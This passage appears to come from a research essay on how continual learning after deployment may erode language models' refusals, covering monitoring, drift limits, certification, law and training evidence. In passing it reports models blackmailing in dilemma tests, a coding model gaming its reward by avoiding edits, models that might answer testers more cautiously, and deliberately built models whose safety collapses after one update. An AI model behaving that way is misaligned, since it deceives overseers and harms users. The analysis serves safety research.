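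Correcting the cause of a problem may take less work than returning to an earlier version of the model. Jackson and colleagues describe how the coding model Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Their monitoring showed a sharp drop in the share of responses that edited code, and they changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. This is good evidence that people can correct a model while it keeps learning from use. But a loss of safety behaviour may be harder to notice, because programmers soon get annoyed by too few edits, while a user who receives harmful help has no reason to complain.

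Another proposal is to make updates reversible by holding each one back until a monitor has approved the output it came from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects this to reduce performance only slightly. It would stop a model from learning from its own rejected answers, but it would do little about safety erosion, because training on a harmless summary that any reasonable monitor would approve can still weaken refusals.

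A stricter method keeps the original model running alongside the new one. While the new model writes an answer, the system adds up how far its token probabilities diverge from the original's, and the original takes over once the total passes a limit. This would be a useful way to bound updates, because it limits changes in behaviour rather than the size of the weight change.

The limit would be difficult to set. If the original model gives a refusal a 99% chance at the first token and the new model gives it 1%, with the rest going to a compliant opening, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that token is about 4.5. A legitimate 500-token answer that differs by 0.01 per token adds up to 5. A single limit on the total would therefore interrupt answers that use new knowledge as readily as answers that should have been refusals, unless the system counted the opening tokens separately. The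 operator would also have to pay to run two models.

### Safety training that lasts longer

Better initial training would reduce the need for these countermeasures, if its effects survived later updates. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining good behaviour worked better than just demonstrating it. In their ethical-dilemma tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the training examples also discussed the model's values and reasons, the rate fell to 3%.

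The team's most efficient training data was conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

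Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement in alignment persisted through later reinforcement learning, which makes this the most relevant result for continual learning. However, Anthropic designed that later training and counts its reinforcement learning among the steps that make Claude safer, so it was an easier test than months of training on whatever customers want.

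In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 independent evaluations, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute but without those conversations. They then fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model trained on the conversations still had better alignment scores afterwards, and its scores fell less. They say that isolating the sources of these effects needs further work, but the result is encouraging because harmful data usually does more damage than the harmless data that the forecast is mainly about.

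However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little lasting effect from training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs after pretraining but before the final training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on the two kinds of documents scored about the same. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and tests, so it is unclear why only Anthropic's improvement lasted.

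Extra safety training might also change a model's behaviour only in contexts similar to those in that training. It would then do little to protect a model that is repeatedly used in unfamiliar contexts.

The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI covered only one later stage of training, but continual learning would involve many. A more direct test would put two versions of a model, one with the extra safety training and one without, through the same long series of harmless fine-tuning runs. If the version with the extra training started with a lower ASR but then lost safety at the same rate, the training would only delay the problem. If it lost less safety with each run, developers would have much more time between repairs.

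## Testing a model whose weights keep changing

Developers can repair a model between updates only if they notice that it needs repair. Premise 5 is therefore also a claim that testers can't keep up with a model whose weights change every few hours.

### Why test results expire

If a model keeps learning after a safety institute has tested it, the institute's report gradually stops describing the model people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the evaluation of such a model has a "half-life". Nobody has measured this half-life for a deployed system, and it would depend on the training method as well as time. In the three-task chains, Llama's original test result was badly out of date after one ordinary fine-tuning run, but still about right after three runs with distillation.

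Safety test results can become outdated even if the model refuses as often as before. In the imaginary CodeBot story, the assistant also learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Any harmful answer it then gave would be more useful to a criminal. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. A test that only counts refusals would miss both changes.

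In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk updated in February 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan says that current safety tests cost too much to repeat continually. How much this matters depends on how many models there are and how often they update. In one of Chan's hypothetical futures, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day (500 models × 1,440 minutes).

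With frequent testing, models may also adapt to the tests if test conversations enter the training data. An operator can keep these conversations out, but a milder problem remains because releasing only the versions that pass favours those that happen to suit the test questions.

### A proof about question-and-answer tests

Even a perfect test of today's model may not reveal how it will behave after the next update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call a model aligned if it never gives any of a set of forbidden answers, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one gradient step of any size on a given dataset. They proved that, for any set of forbidden answers and any update data, including harmless data, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned. A tester who sees only the model's answers can't distinguish such a model from a robustly aligned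 one, even with unlimited questions.

Two models can give the same answers before an update and different answers after it, because different weights can produce the same answers and the effect of an update depends on the weights. For example, a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, might multiply its input by *a* × *b*. It returns every input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1, so no test of its answers can distinguish these two versions. If each version is then trained for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, the first answers 1.02 to that input and the second answers 2.00.

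The proof rests on several assumptions:

- A simple network stands in for the language model, and only its last two layers change.
- The update is a single gradient step with squared error as the loss, although Bakman and colleagues say the result extends to other losses.
- The model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise the step would change nothing.
- The update data and the forbidden request overlap in the model's internal representation, but don't line up exactly.

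These conditions are fairly mild for a result about what is possible. The definition of robustness is stricter than an operator needs, because a large enough step can ruin any model. For example, ordinary Mistral-7B stopped working properly after one step at a learning rate of 0.001.

The theorem proves that such fragile models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training commonly produces them. For their experiments, they deliberately made fragile versions of two language models and compared them with the ordinary versions. The table shows the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that each model answered safely before and after one training step on harmless data.

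| Model | Before | After general instructions (Alpaca) | After general instructions (Dolly) | After maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Ordinary Llama hardly changed. Ordinary Mistral lost up to 6.6 points, more than sampling error would easily explain with 500 requests. This looks like mild safety erosion, nothing like the collapse of the fragile version. The fragility also disappeared at a learning rate of 0.00001, where the altered models either failed the initial tests or did not change.

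Bakman and colleagues also conclude that larger models can contain more hidden misbehaviour. Their experiment varied the number of trainable weights by changing the rank of a LoRA addition to one 3-billion-parameter model, so it is only indirect evidence about model size.

The theorem matters most to regulators and customers who can question a model but can't see its weights. It doesn't rule out testing an updated copy of the model, which someone with access to the weights could do. The trial update would have to resemble the real one, since a training step on maths barely exposed the fragile models.

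Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that trial updates also help predict the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. They used a pilot run with a quarter of the training steps to forecast which answers on unrelated subjects the full run would change. Given one answer that changed and one that didn't, the forecast ranked the pair correctly 85% to 96% of the time in seven of eight cases. Forecasts based on the update's stated subject or its training data did about as well as chance.

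### Limits on how far a model may drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes setting a measurable limit on how far a deployed model can move from the version that testers examined, and testing the model again if it exceeds that limit. The main difficulty is deciding what to measure. In January 2026 the initiative described this and its other proposals as not fully developed.

The size of the change in the weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a layer with almost unchanged weights can still produce very different output if its input shifts. Limiting shifts in the model's internal state isn't enough either, because an operator can check that state only on sample requests, and changes to the weights can still alter the responses to other requests.

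Usama and Qadir measured changes in decisions instead. Before each update, the developer declares which subject it should affect, and every changed answer on any other subject counts as leakage:

leakage = changed answers outside the declared subject ÷ all answers outside it

The tests covered models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used mainly multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.1 points even though 7.7% of those answers had switched between right and wrong, so a routine accuracy test would not have shown a problem. Leakage from medical training into other subjects was still about 7% at 72 billion parameters.

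Across 256 trained models, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models on the other subjects. An operator could compute this divergence after each update without knowing the right answers, so it is a practical trigger for further tests.

A model can stay within a limit on average change and still stop refusing harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the model could go from refusing all of them to complying with all of them while changing only 0.1% of its decisions. The operator would need a separate limit for harmful requests.

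Small permitted changes can also accumulate. Usama and Qadir proved that the total drift outside all the declared subjects can't exceed the sum of the leakage from each update. If each update may leak 2%, that limit reaches 100% after 50 updates and no longer guarantees anything. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, that takes about ten days. Comparing the updated model directly with the original gives a much tighter limit. Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row, once with ordinary training and once with a form of distillation that preserves the previous model's decisions.

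| After four updates | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured drift, ordinary training | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Measured drift, with distillation | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Guaranteed limit with distillation, from direct comparison | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Guaranteed limit with distillation, from adding up the updates | 12.0% | 17.6% |

Drift limits therefore look workable for models trained to stay close to their earlier versions. A model trained in the ordinary way would exceed a tight limit almost immediately, so the operator would have to retest it after every update.

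### Update logs

Detailed logs of what a model learned from its users would be useful mainly after something goes wrong. Suppose an operator discovers that refusals have failed, and it has released 67 versions since the last full test. If it saved every version, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeat. Seven tests would find that version, and the operator could then check the log to see what it had learned.

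This works for a sudden failure. But if each update removed a fraction of a point, there would be no single bad version to find, and the log would contain thousands of harmless conversations about German summaries or Python. Logs of training data also don't record what the model learned from the data, so investigators need the saved weights too. Keeping the data for years would create a privacy problem, because they come from users' conversations.

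### Separating the fixed and learning parts

Another proposal is to build models with a stable part that holds the safety behaviour and a separate part that learns. Chan draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured knowledge as a web. Experience easily changes the beliefs at its edge, but people hold much more tightly to those near the centre, such as logic and basic values. Chan asks whether developers could adapt methods such as replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to give a model unchanging core beliefs.

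Freezing some of the weights would not be enough. Asif and Amiri's model lost refusals even though all its original weights stayed fixed. The separation is more secure if the fixed part is a whole model. Usama and Qadir considered a router that sends questions on the declared subject to the updated model and the rest to the old one. Answers to the other questions can't change, but the operator loses 10% to 25% of the intended effect because the judge that sorts the questions recognised only 63% to 77% of the relevant ones. If the declared subject were medicine, a harmful medical question would also go to the updated model.

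A separate classifier that screens requests and answers would also cover that case. Chan lists this among the methods that might still work. However, the classifier could miss kinds of harmful answers that the main model could not yet give when developers trained the classifier.

### Continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests replacing a single approval with continuous monitoring, letting regulators see a model's behaviour in real time. Checking a result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good raises the error rate. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an operator who recalculated a standard 95% confidence bound after every five answers wrongly certified 33% of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit. The intended error rate was 5%.

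They instead use statistical limits that remain valid however often someone checks. If *t* comparisons between the old and new models have revealed no changed answers, and α is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate, leakage is at most

ln((t + 1) ÷ α) ÷ t

With α at 5%, 457 comparisons bring this below 2%. That is few enough to repeat every five hours. Training a model that passes is harder. None of the ordinary LoRA updates qualified, even at a 5% limit, but six updates trained to preserve earlier decisions did after 200 to 1,750 comparisons.

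The guarantee normally requires fresh questions for every update. An operator who picks the best of four candidates each time can reuse the same questions, but the permitted error must then shrink by a factor of four with every update. At a 2% limit, this adds about 70 comparisons per update, even if no answer changes. A set of 12,000 questions would last about 150 updates, or a month at Cursor's pace. The problem Chan raises about repeated tests is therefore manageable, provided the model never trains on the questions.

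These certificates don't extend to open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir changed only which requests an unchanged model processed together, which slightly alters its rounding, and 11% to 21% of its replies changed in substance. With that much noise, no update could qualify for a certificate. A choice between refusing and complying is closer to a multiple-choice answer than to a chat reply, so certifying refusals may be feasible. Certifying honesty, or good conduct during a long task, looks much harder.

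Chan suggests metamorphic testing for cases where the right answers change. The tester checks that a model responds the same way in two situations when the difference between them shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. A similar test could compare a model's responses to harmful requests in German and English, but a model that no longer refused in either language would pass.

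### Monitoring internal mechanisms

Testers could check whether the mechanism behind a model's refusals is still intact, rather than whether the model still refuses. According to the initiative, checking perhaps 50 internal features would take less work than sampling an enormous range of requests, operators could do it after every batch of updates, and it might reveal damage before behaviour changed.

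The evidence so far is discouraging for the simplest alarm, one that goes off when the refusal direction rotates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that whether the direction stayed in place did not reliably indicate whether a model behaved safely. Such an alarm would have gone off even when replay had made a model safer.

A change in a known mechanism could still be a reason to run more behavioural tests. It can't replace those tests until researchers learn how such mechanisms change during training, which the initiative describes as a research gap. Chan notes that probes classifying a request from the model's internal state perform about as well as language-model classifiers at a fraction of the cost, but nobody has yet applied them to continual learning. Weight updates also change the internal state that a probe reads, so an old probe could become unreliable without any visible sign.

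### What the law assumes about model versions

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that some AI laws treat a model as a finished product. These laws roughly estimate what a model can do from the computing power used to train it, and they rely on audits before release. Both the estimate and the audits become less reliable if the model gains abilities through use. He cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples of laws with computing thresholds.

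The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) partly supports this argument. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer's own continual updates would therefore count towards the total, though training by a customer apparently would not. The threshold is a poor guide to safety erosion, because runs far too small to affect the total can do serious damage. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 7.5 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Runs of roughly this size have seriously weakened refusals.

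SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report. A company could reasonably treat every five-hour update as minor and never file a new report, even if a hundred updates together had transformed the model. The law's rule on internal use suits a learning system better, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, regardless of the model's version.

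Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced a different paragraph of the article in July and did not change this rule. The rule doesn't cover most ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk.

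This exemption works only if providers can predict what an update will change. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, ordinary LoRA training on a new subject or rule changed some of the model's answers, and between 7% and 36% of those changed answers were within the declared scope. A provider who declares that a system will keep learning medicine therefore can't assume its behaviour outside medicine will stay the same. An unplanned loss of refusals would presumably fall outside the exemption, since no provider would declare it in advance, but a new assessment would follow only if somebody noticed the loss.

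Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a model's behaviour. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally between clients. The agent caused the change, but the company that built the model is much better able to detect it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation research centre CERRE, points out that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider under European law, with a provider's duties. CERRE wants lawmakers to clarify when those duties arise and how far they extend. An insurance agent could hardly run the tests those duties might require.

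The July amendment requires the Commission to publish, by 2 September 2027, guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. That guidance could specify how often a provider should retest a system that keeps learning, and which earlier version to compare it with.

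## How far fine-tuning experiments can stand in for continual learning

Nobody has published refusal figures for a widely used model that keeps learning, so the forecast depends on an analogy between a few rounds of fine-tuning and months or years of learning after deployment. The table compares a typical series of fine-tuning runs with a deployed model that keeps learning, built roughly like Cursor's Composer. The last column shows how each difference is likely to affect the experiments' estimate of the risk.

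| | Fine-tuning experiments | Deployed learner | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Mostly 7 to 9 billion parameters | Much larger | Unclear |
| Number of updates | Three to five runs of hundreds of gradient steps | Possibly thousands a year, each probably gentler | Too high per update, perhaps too low in total |
| Source of data | Public datasets | Users' conversations and work | Probably too low |
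| Training signal | Supplied answers to copy | Rewards for the model's own answers | Too high if the reward is for correct work, too low if it is for pleasing users |
| Weights trained | Usually a LoRA addition | Possibly all of them | Probably too low |
| Safety data in the mix | None, except in tests of defences | Probably some | Too high |
| Checks between updates | Usually no intervention | Tests before each release | Too high |

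Studies conflict on whether larger models keep their safety behaviour better. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues averaged over their LoRA settings, only the 1-billion-parameter model ended more harmful than it began, while both 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before. But Llama-2 lost more safety at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and self-training made a 70-billion-parameter model less safe. These results don't show a trend clear enough to extend to leading commercial models.

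A model updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions a year, 350 times the number in Guo and colleagues' chain of five fine-tuning runs. Each update would probably do less damage to safety behaviour than one of those runs, but no experiment has lasted long enough to show whether the total damage would also be smaller.

Users' data could be worse for safety than the public datasets used in experiments. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), harmless examples can weaken safety when the model would at first have refused them. Training on a helpful answer then teaches the model to comply where it would have refused, and this change can spread to harmful requests. A model that keeps learning after deployment would receive many such examples, because users want it to stop refusing reasonable questions, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Most conversations,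 however, contain no such examples.

The evidence on LoRA comes from image models. *SPQR* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, found that LoRA generally harmed safety less than training all the weights, and that larger LoRA additions did more harm. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, trained small image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, first changing only the last part of the network and then progressively more of it. Training more layers led to larger updates and more forgetting. It also changed which of five methods against forgetting worked best, so the defence that works best in LoRA experiments might not work best in a system like Composer, which updates all its weights.

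The last two rows are reasons to expect the deployed learner to lose less safety behaviour than the models in the experiments. Replay protected refusals in the three-task chains, though it only slowed their decline in the five-domain chain. Cursor could also correct Composer while the model kept learning, which was not possible in any of the undefended experiments.

A deployed model that keeps learning will go through many updates and receive a stream of user requests, but it will have safety data and tests only if its developer adds them. Experiments without these precautions are therefore a better guide to what happens when a developer is careless than when a developer is careful.

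### The objection that forgetting will be solved first

A more basic objection is that nobody will release a learner that behaves like the models in these experiments. Suppose a coding assistant learned a customer's new program but became worse at Python in the process. Customers would go back to a frozen model. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how far memory and context can replace weight updates, describes roughly this problem in current models, where updating weights during use usually causes catastrophic forgetting unless the updates are very small.

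On this view, continual learning will become a product only after somebody finds a training method that preserves what a model already knows, such as Python, French and chemistry. Refusals depend on the same weights as this knowledge, so the method should preserve them too, even if nobody designed it for safety. Experiments with plain fine-tuning would then be evidence only about a method that developers had abandoned.

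The objection is serious because it relies on a premise of the forecast, that nothing separates safety from ability. If that is true, protection should spread from one to the other as easily as damage does.

Candidates for such a method already exist. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes claims that self-distillation lets models learn new tasks almost seamlessly, without catastrophic forgetting. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained this way on programming problems avoided serious losses on three tests of other abilities, including instruction following and general knowledge. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests the idea that a model may direct its weight updates more precisely if it can tell from its input which task it is doing.

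The best evidence for the objection is a single run in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. LwF, a general method against forgetting that needs no stored safety data, protected refusals and prevented nearly all the safety loss from maths training.

However, a model can also keep its new skills while losing its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured forgetting in their undefended chains of three tasks as the drop from the model's best score to its final score on the first two tasks. The average drop was at most 2.3 points. Over the same kind of chain, the mean attack success rate (ASR) rose by 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 points on Llama. Mistral's score for completing code, which was 9.8 before any training, still averaged about 54 at the end. A company that tested only the skills it had taught the model would have found very little forgetting and missed the rise in ASR.

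Refusals may be easier to lose than skills because of how models learn them. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the first five words of models' answers to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary requests. The most common opening accounted for over 20% of answers to harmful requests, but about 1% of answers to ordinary ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". The team suspected that a model learns such a stock opening as an isolated habit, with little connection to the meaning of the request.

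To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, with an unrelated fixed sentence or with a natural reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The gradients were similar too. On the same four harmful requests, the gradient had a length of 58.6 for the stock refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for natural replies. (The comparison can't separate the effects of length, meaning and familiar wording.)

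Natural replies left the models safer in the end but did not consistently slow the loss of safety behaviour. The figures below are the shares of AdvBench requests answered harmfully after safety training and again after further harmless training.

| Model | Stock refusals | Natural replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |

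On Mistral, the rise was 63 points with stock refusals and 60 points with natural replies. On Qwen, it was slightly larger with natural replies. Formulaic wording therefore can't be the main reason for the loss in these two models, and it is still partly unclear why models lose refusals but keep their skills.

The figures from the three-task chains also do not settle whether the model lost safety behaviour in particular or forgot things generally. The 2.3 points cover only tasks that the model had learned at most two runs earlier. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test whether it also became worse at things it could do before the chain began, such as mathematics or ordinary conversation. If those abilities fell as far as refusals did, the result would be general forgetting, and a method that fixed it might restore both the abilities and the refusals. A point of code similarity is also not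 comparable to a point of ASR.

More importantly, plain fine-tuning isn't designed to retain everything a model has learned, though it happened to retain two recent tasks. A model that had to stay useful through thousands of updates would need a method designed for retention, and models trained with some of those methods still refuse harmful requests.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what "solved" means. If a method keeps a model's behaviour the same on every kind of request outside the new material, refusals are safe. But to sell a product, companies only need a method that preserves what customers notice and what their own tests measure. Even that can be hard to judge from a few tests. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained models on a series of subjects and found that on-policy self-distillation was a strong way to specialise but fragile for continual learning, despite encouraging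 results on general abilities elsewhere.

Developers might also build models that keep learning usefully without deliberately solving the problem of forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. If forgetting skills is only a minor obstacle for large models, developers have less reason to adopt a strong method for preventing it, and without one, refusals would not be protected as a by-product.

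The objection makes the forecast less likely to be right, particularly for models trained to stay close to their earlier behaviour in general. The objection would be much stronger if someone showed that a training method that uses no safety data preserved refusals over a long series of updates.

### Whether on-policy training forgets less

On-policy training could plausibly reduce forgetting, because the model learns from its own answers instead of someone else's. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with training models to copy supplied answers, using the same questions for both. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no explicit penalty for moving away from the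 original model.

In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and others by copying answers. They compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between scores on the new task and on unrelated tests. As the reinforcement learning models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. The models trained to copy answers reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on unrelated tests fell much more, especially after training on maths.

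The explanation is that many different sets of answers would solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. The nearest way to be always right is to keep its own correct answers and make each of them four times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old behaviour to the new is then

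ln(1 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.4

Now suppose a textbook gives a correct answer that the model would have produced only 0.1% of the time. A model that learns to always give that answer has moved by ln(1 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 6.9, with the same gain in accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a tiny network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Whichever training method they used, the amount the network forgot about clothing followed the same curve when plotted against its divergence from the original model on the new task. That divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%.

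Reinforcement learning was not essential for reducing forgetting. When the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and trained it on those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Penalties for wrong answers also made little difference.

These results weaken the case for treating plain fine-tuning as a model of future learners. But none of the tests of earlier abilities measured refusals, and every model learned one task from its original state. Each update to a continual learner would favour a solution close to its latest version, not its original one, so many small changes can still add up to a large one. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open how forgetting behaves in the largest models.

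Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, put 1,418 harmful prompts to Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program can check the answer. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models that other groups had trained on supplied reasoning text, it rose by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers maintains safety.

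The results for individual models are less reassuring. These figures are for the largest of the five test sets, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 7B, pretrained only | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Maths model, 7B, pretrained only | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% |
| General model, 7B, pretrained only | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% |
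| Chat model, 7B | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Chat model, 7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Chat model, 32B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Chat model, 32B | Supplied reasoning text (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Chat model, 32B | Supplied reasoning text (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% |

The average fall in the share of harmful answers comes entirely from the pretrained maths model, which had no safety training to lose. Over all 1,418 prompts, the three runs that started from chat models raised that share by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the 32-billion-parameter run raised it by 4.0. The 5.8-point rise shown in the table for the 32-billion-parameter run is about four times the sampling error.

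On-policy training still looks much safer than training a model to copy supplied text, which made the same 32-billion-parameter chat model lose about six times as much safety. However, the groups used different data and the supplied text consisted of worked reasoning, so the difference may not come entirely from the training method. Even with on-policy training, the model lost four points in a single run, and nobody has tested whether a second run would add to that loss.

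Cho and colleagues also derive a condition for safety to stay the same. Their formula describes the best policy under a reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. For a given request, let *s* be the chance that an answer is safe, *g* the chance that it earns the reward, and *w* = exp(*g* ÷ β). Then

change in safety = covariance of *s* and *w* ÷ average of *w*

If the reward has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This is plausible for a maths reward. It is not plausible when the reward is a user's approval, because on a harmful request the unsafe answer is the one that pleases. Suppose a model refuses such a request 99% of the time, compliance earns 1, refusal earns 0 and β is 0.1. The odds of compliance become

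(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × e¹⁰ ≈ 222

so the ideal policy complies 99.6% of the time. Cho and colleagues used even weaker penalties, between 0.0001 and 0.001. Real training may stop well short of this limit, since a model that rarely complies gets few chances to earn the reward.

The formula also treats each request separately, so it leaves out the possibility that training on maths changes the answer to a question about weapons because both use the same weights. Premise 3 concerns this effect, which may be why the chat models became slightly less safe.

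Other studies confirm that on-policy training alone does not guarantee that a model stays safe. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, self-training coding models became steadily less safe. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to search the web were as safe as before in ordinary use, but their refusals had become more fragile. *Bait* (2026) reports that when the reward favours harm, reinforcement learning can remove safety behaviour while leaving abilities intact.

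The method could also help earlier, when a model is learning safe behaviour. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned safe behaviour from a teacher model. Later maths training raised its attack success rate (ASR) less if it had learned from the teacher's judgement of its own answers than if it had copied the teacher's answers.

The reward probably matters more to the forecast than whether training is on-policy. A model rewarded for writing code that passes its tests may lose its refusal behaviour much more slowly than the fine-tuning chains suggest, while one rewarded for satisfying users could lose it faster.

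### Byrnes's argument about millions of steps

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that when a learning algorithm changes a network's weights over millions of steps, the only practical way to find out what the network becomes is to run the same algorithm, at the same scale, for all those steps. A frozen model can't compute the result internally, because each step depends on the weights that the previous ones produced. This argument could be used against every fine-tuning experiment meant to stand in for continual learning.

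Byrnes makes this argument against the idea that a language model could learn to imitate a lifelong learner without changing its own weights, and calls it a "narrow, pedagogical point". Using the argument to judge safety forecasts goes beyond that purpose. If it still holds there, we can't tell from five runs on a small model what the thousandth update will do to a large one.

Some of the evidence on safety erosion supports the argument that one fine-tuning run is a poor guide to the distant future. The order of the training tasks can make a large difference, and Bakman and colleagues proved that two models with identical answers can respond very differently to the same update. The argument also applies to reassuring results, so a small loss of safety behaviour after one on-policy run would be no better a guide than a large loss after plain fine-tuning.

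Predicting an average takes less information than predicting every weight. Developers can often estimate a large training run's final loss from smaller runs, even though they can't predict the weights it will produce. Usama and Qadir's pilot runs, with a quarter of the full number of steps, were good predictors of which answers the full run would change. Extending a result by a factor of 4 is much easier than extending it by a factor of 350, however. Short experiments may give useful warnings about long ones, but researchers have to check how far the predictions hold.

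Byrnes also doubts that language models could build up new concepts by training on their own output in a closed loop. Others expect that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning into its weights, will be enough. If Byrnes is right, the most capable continual learners may use a quite different algorithm. They might not have refusals added near the end of training, in which case experiments on Llama and Mistral would be a poor guide to their safety. The forecast would still apply to ordinary language models that companies keep updating.

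### An experiment that would decide between the views

A direct test would need a learner that is useful enough to deploy, a long series of updates and no safety data in its training. It could start from two chat models in the same family, one with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 70 billion. Researchers would train three versions of each:

- The plain learner copies supplied answers through LoRA, to connect the results with existing experiments.
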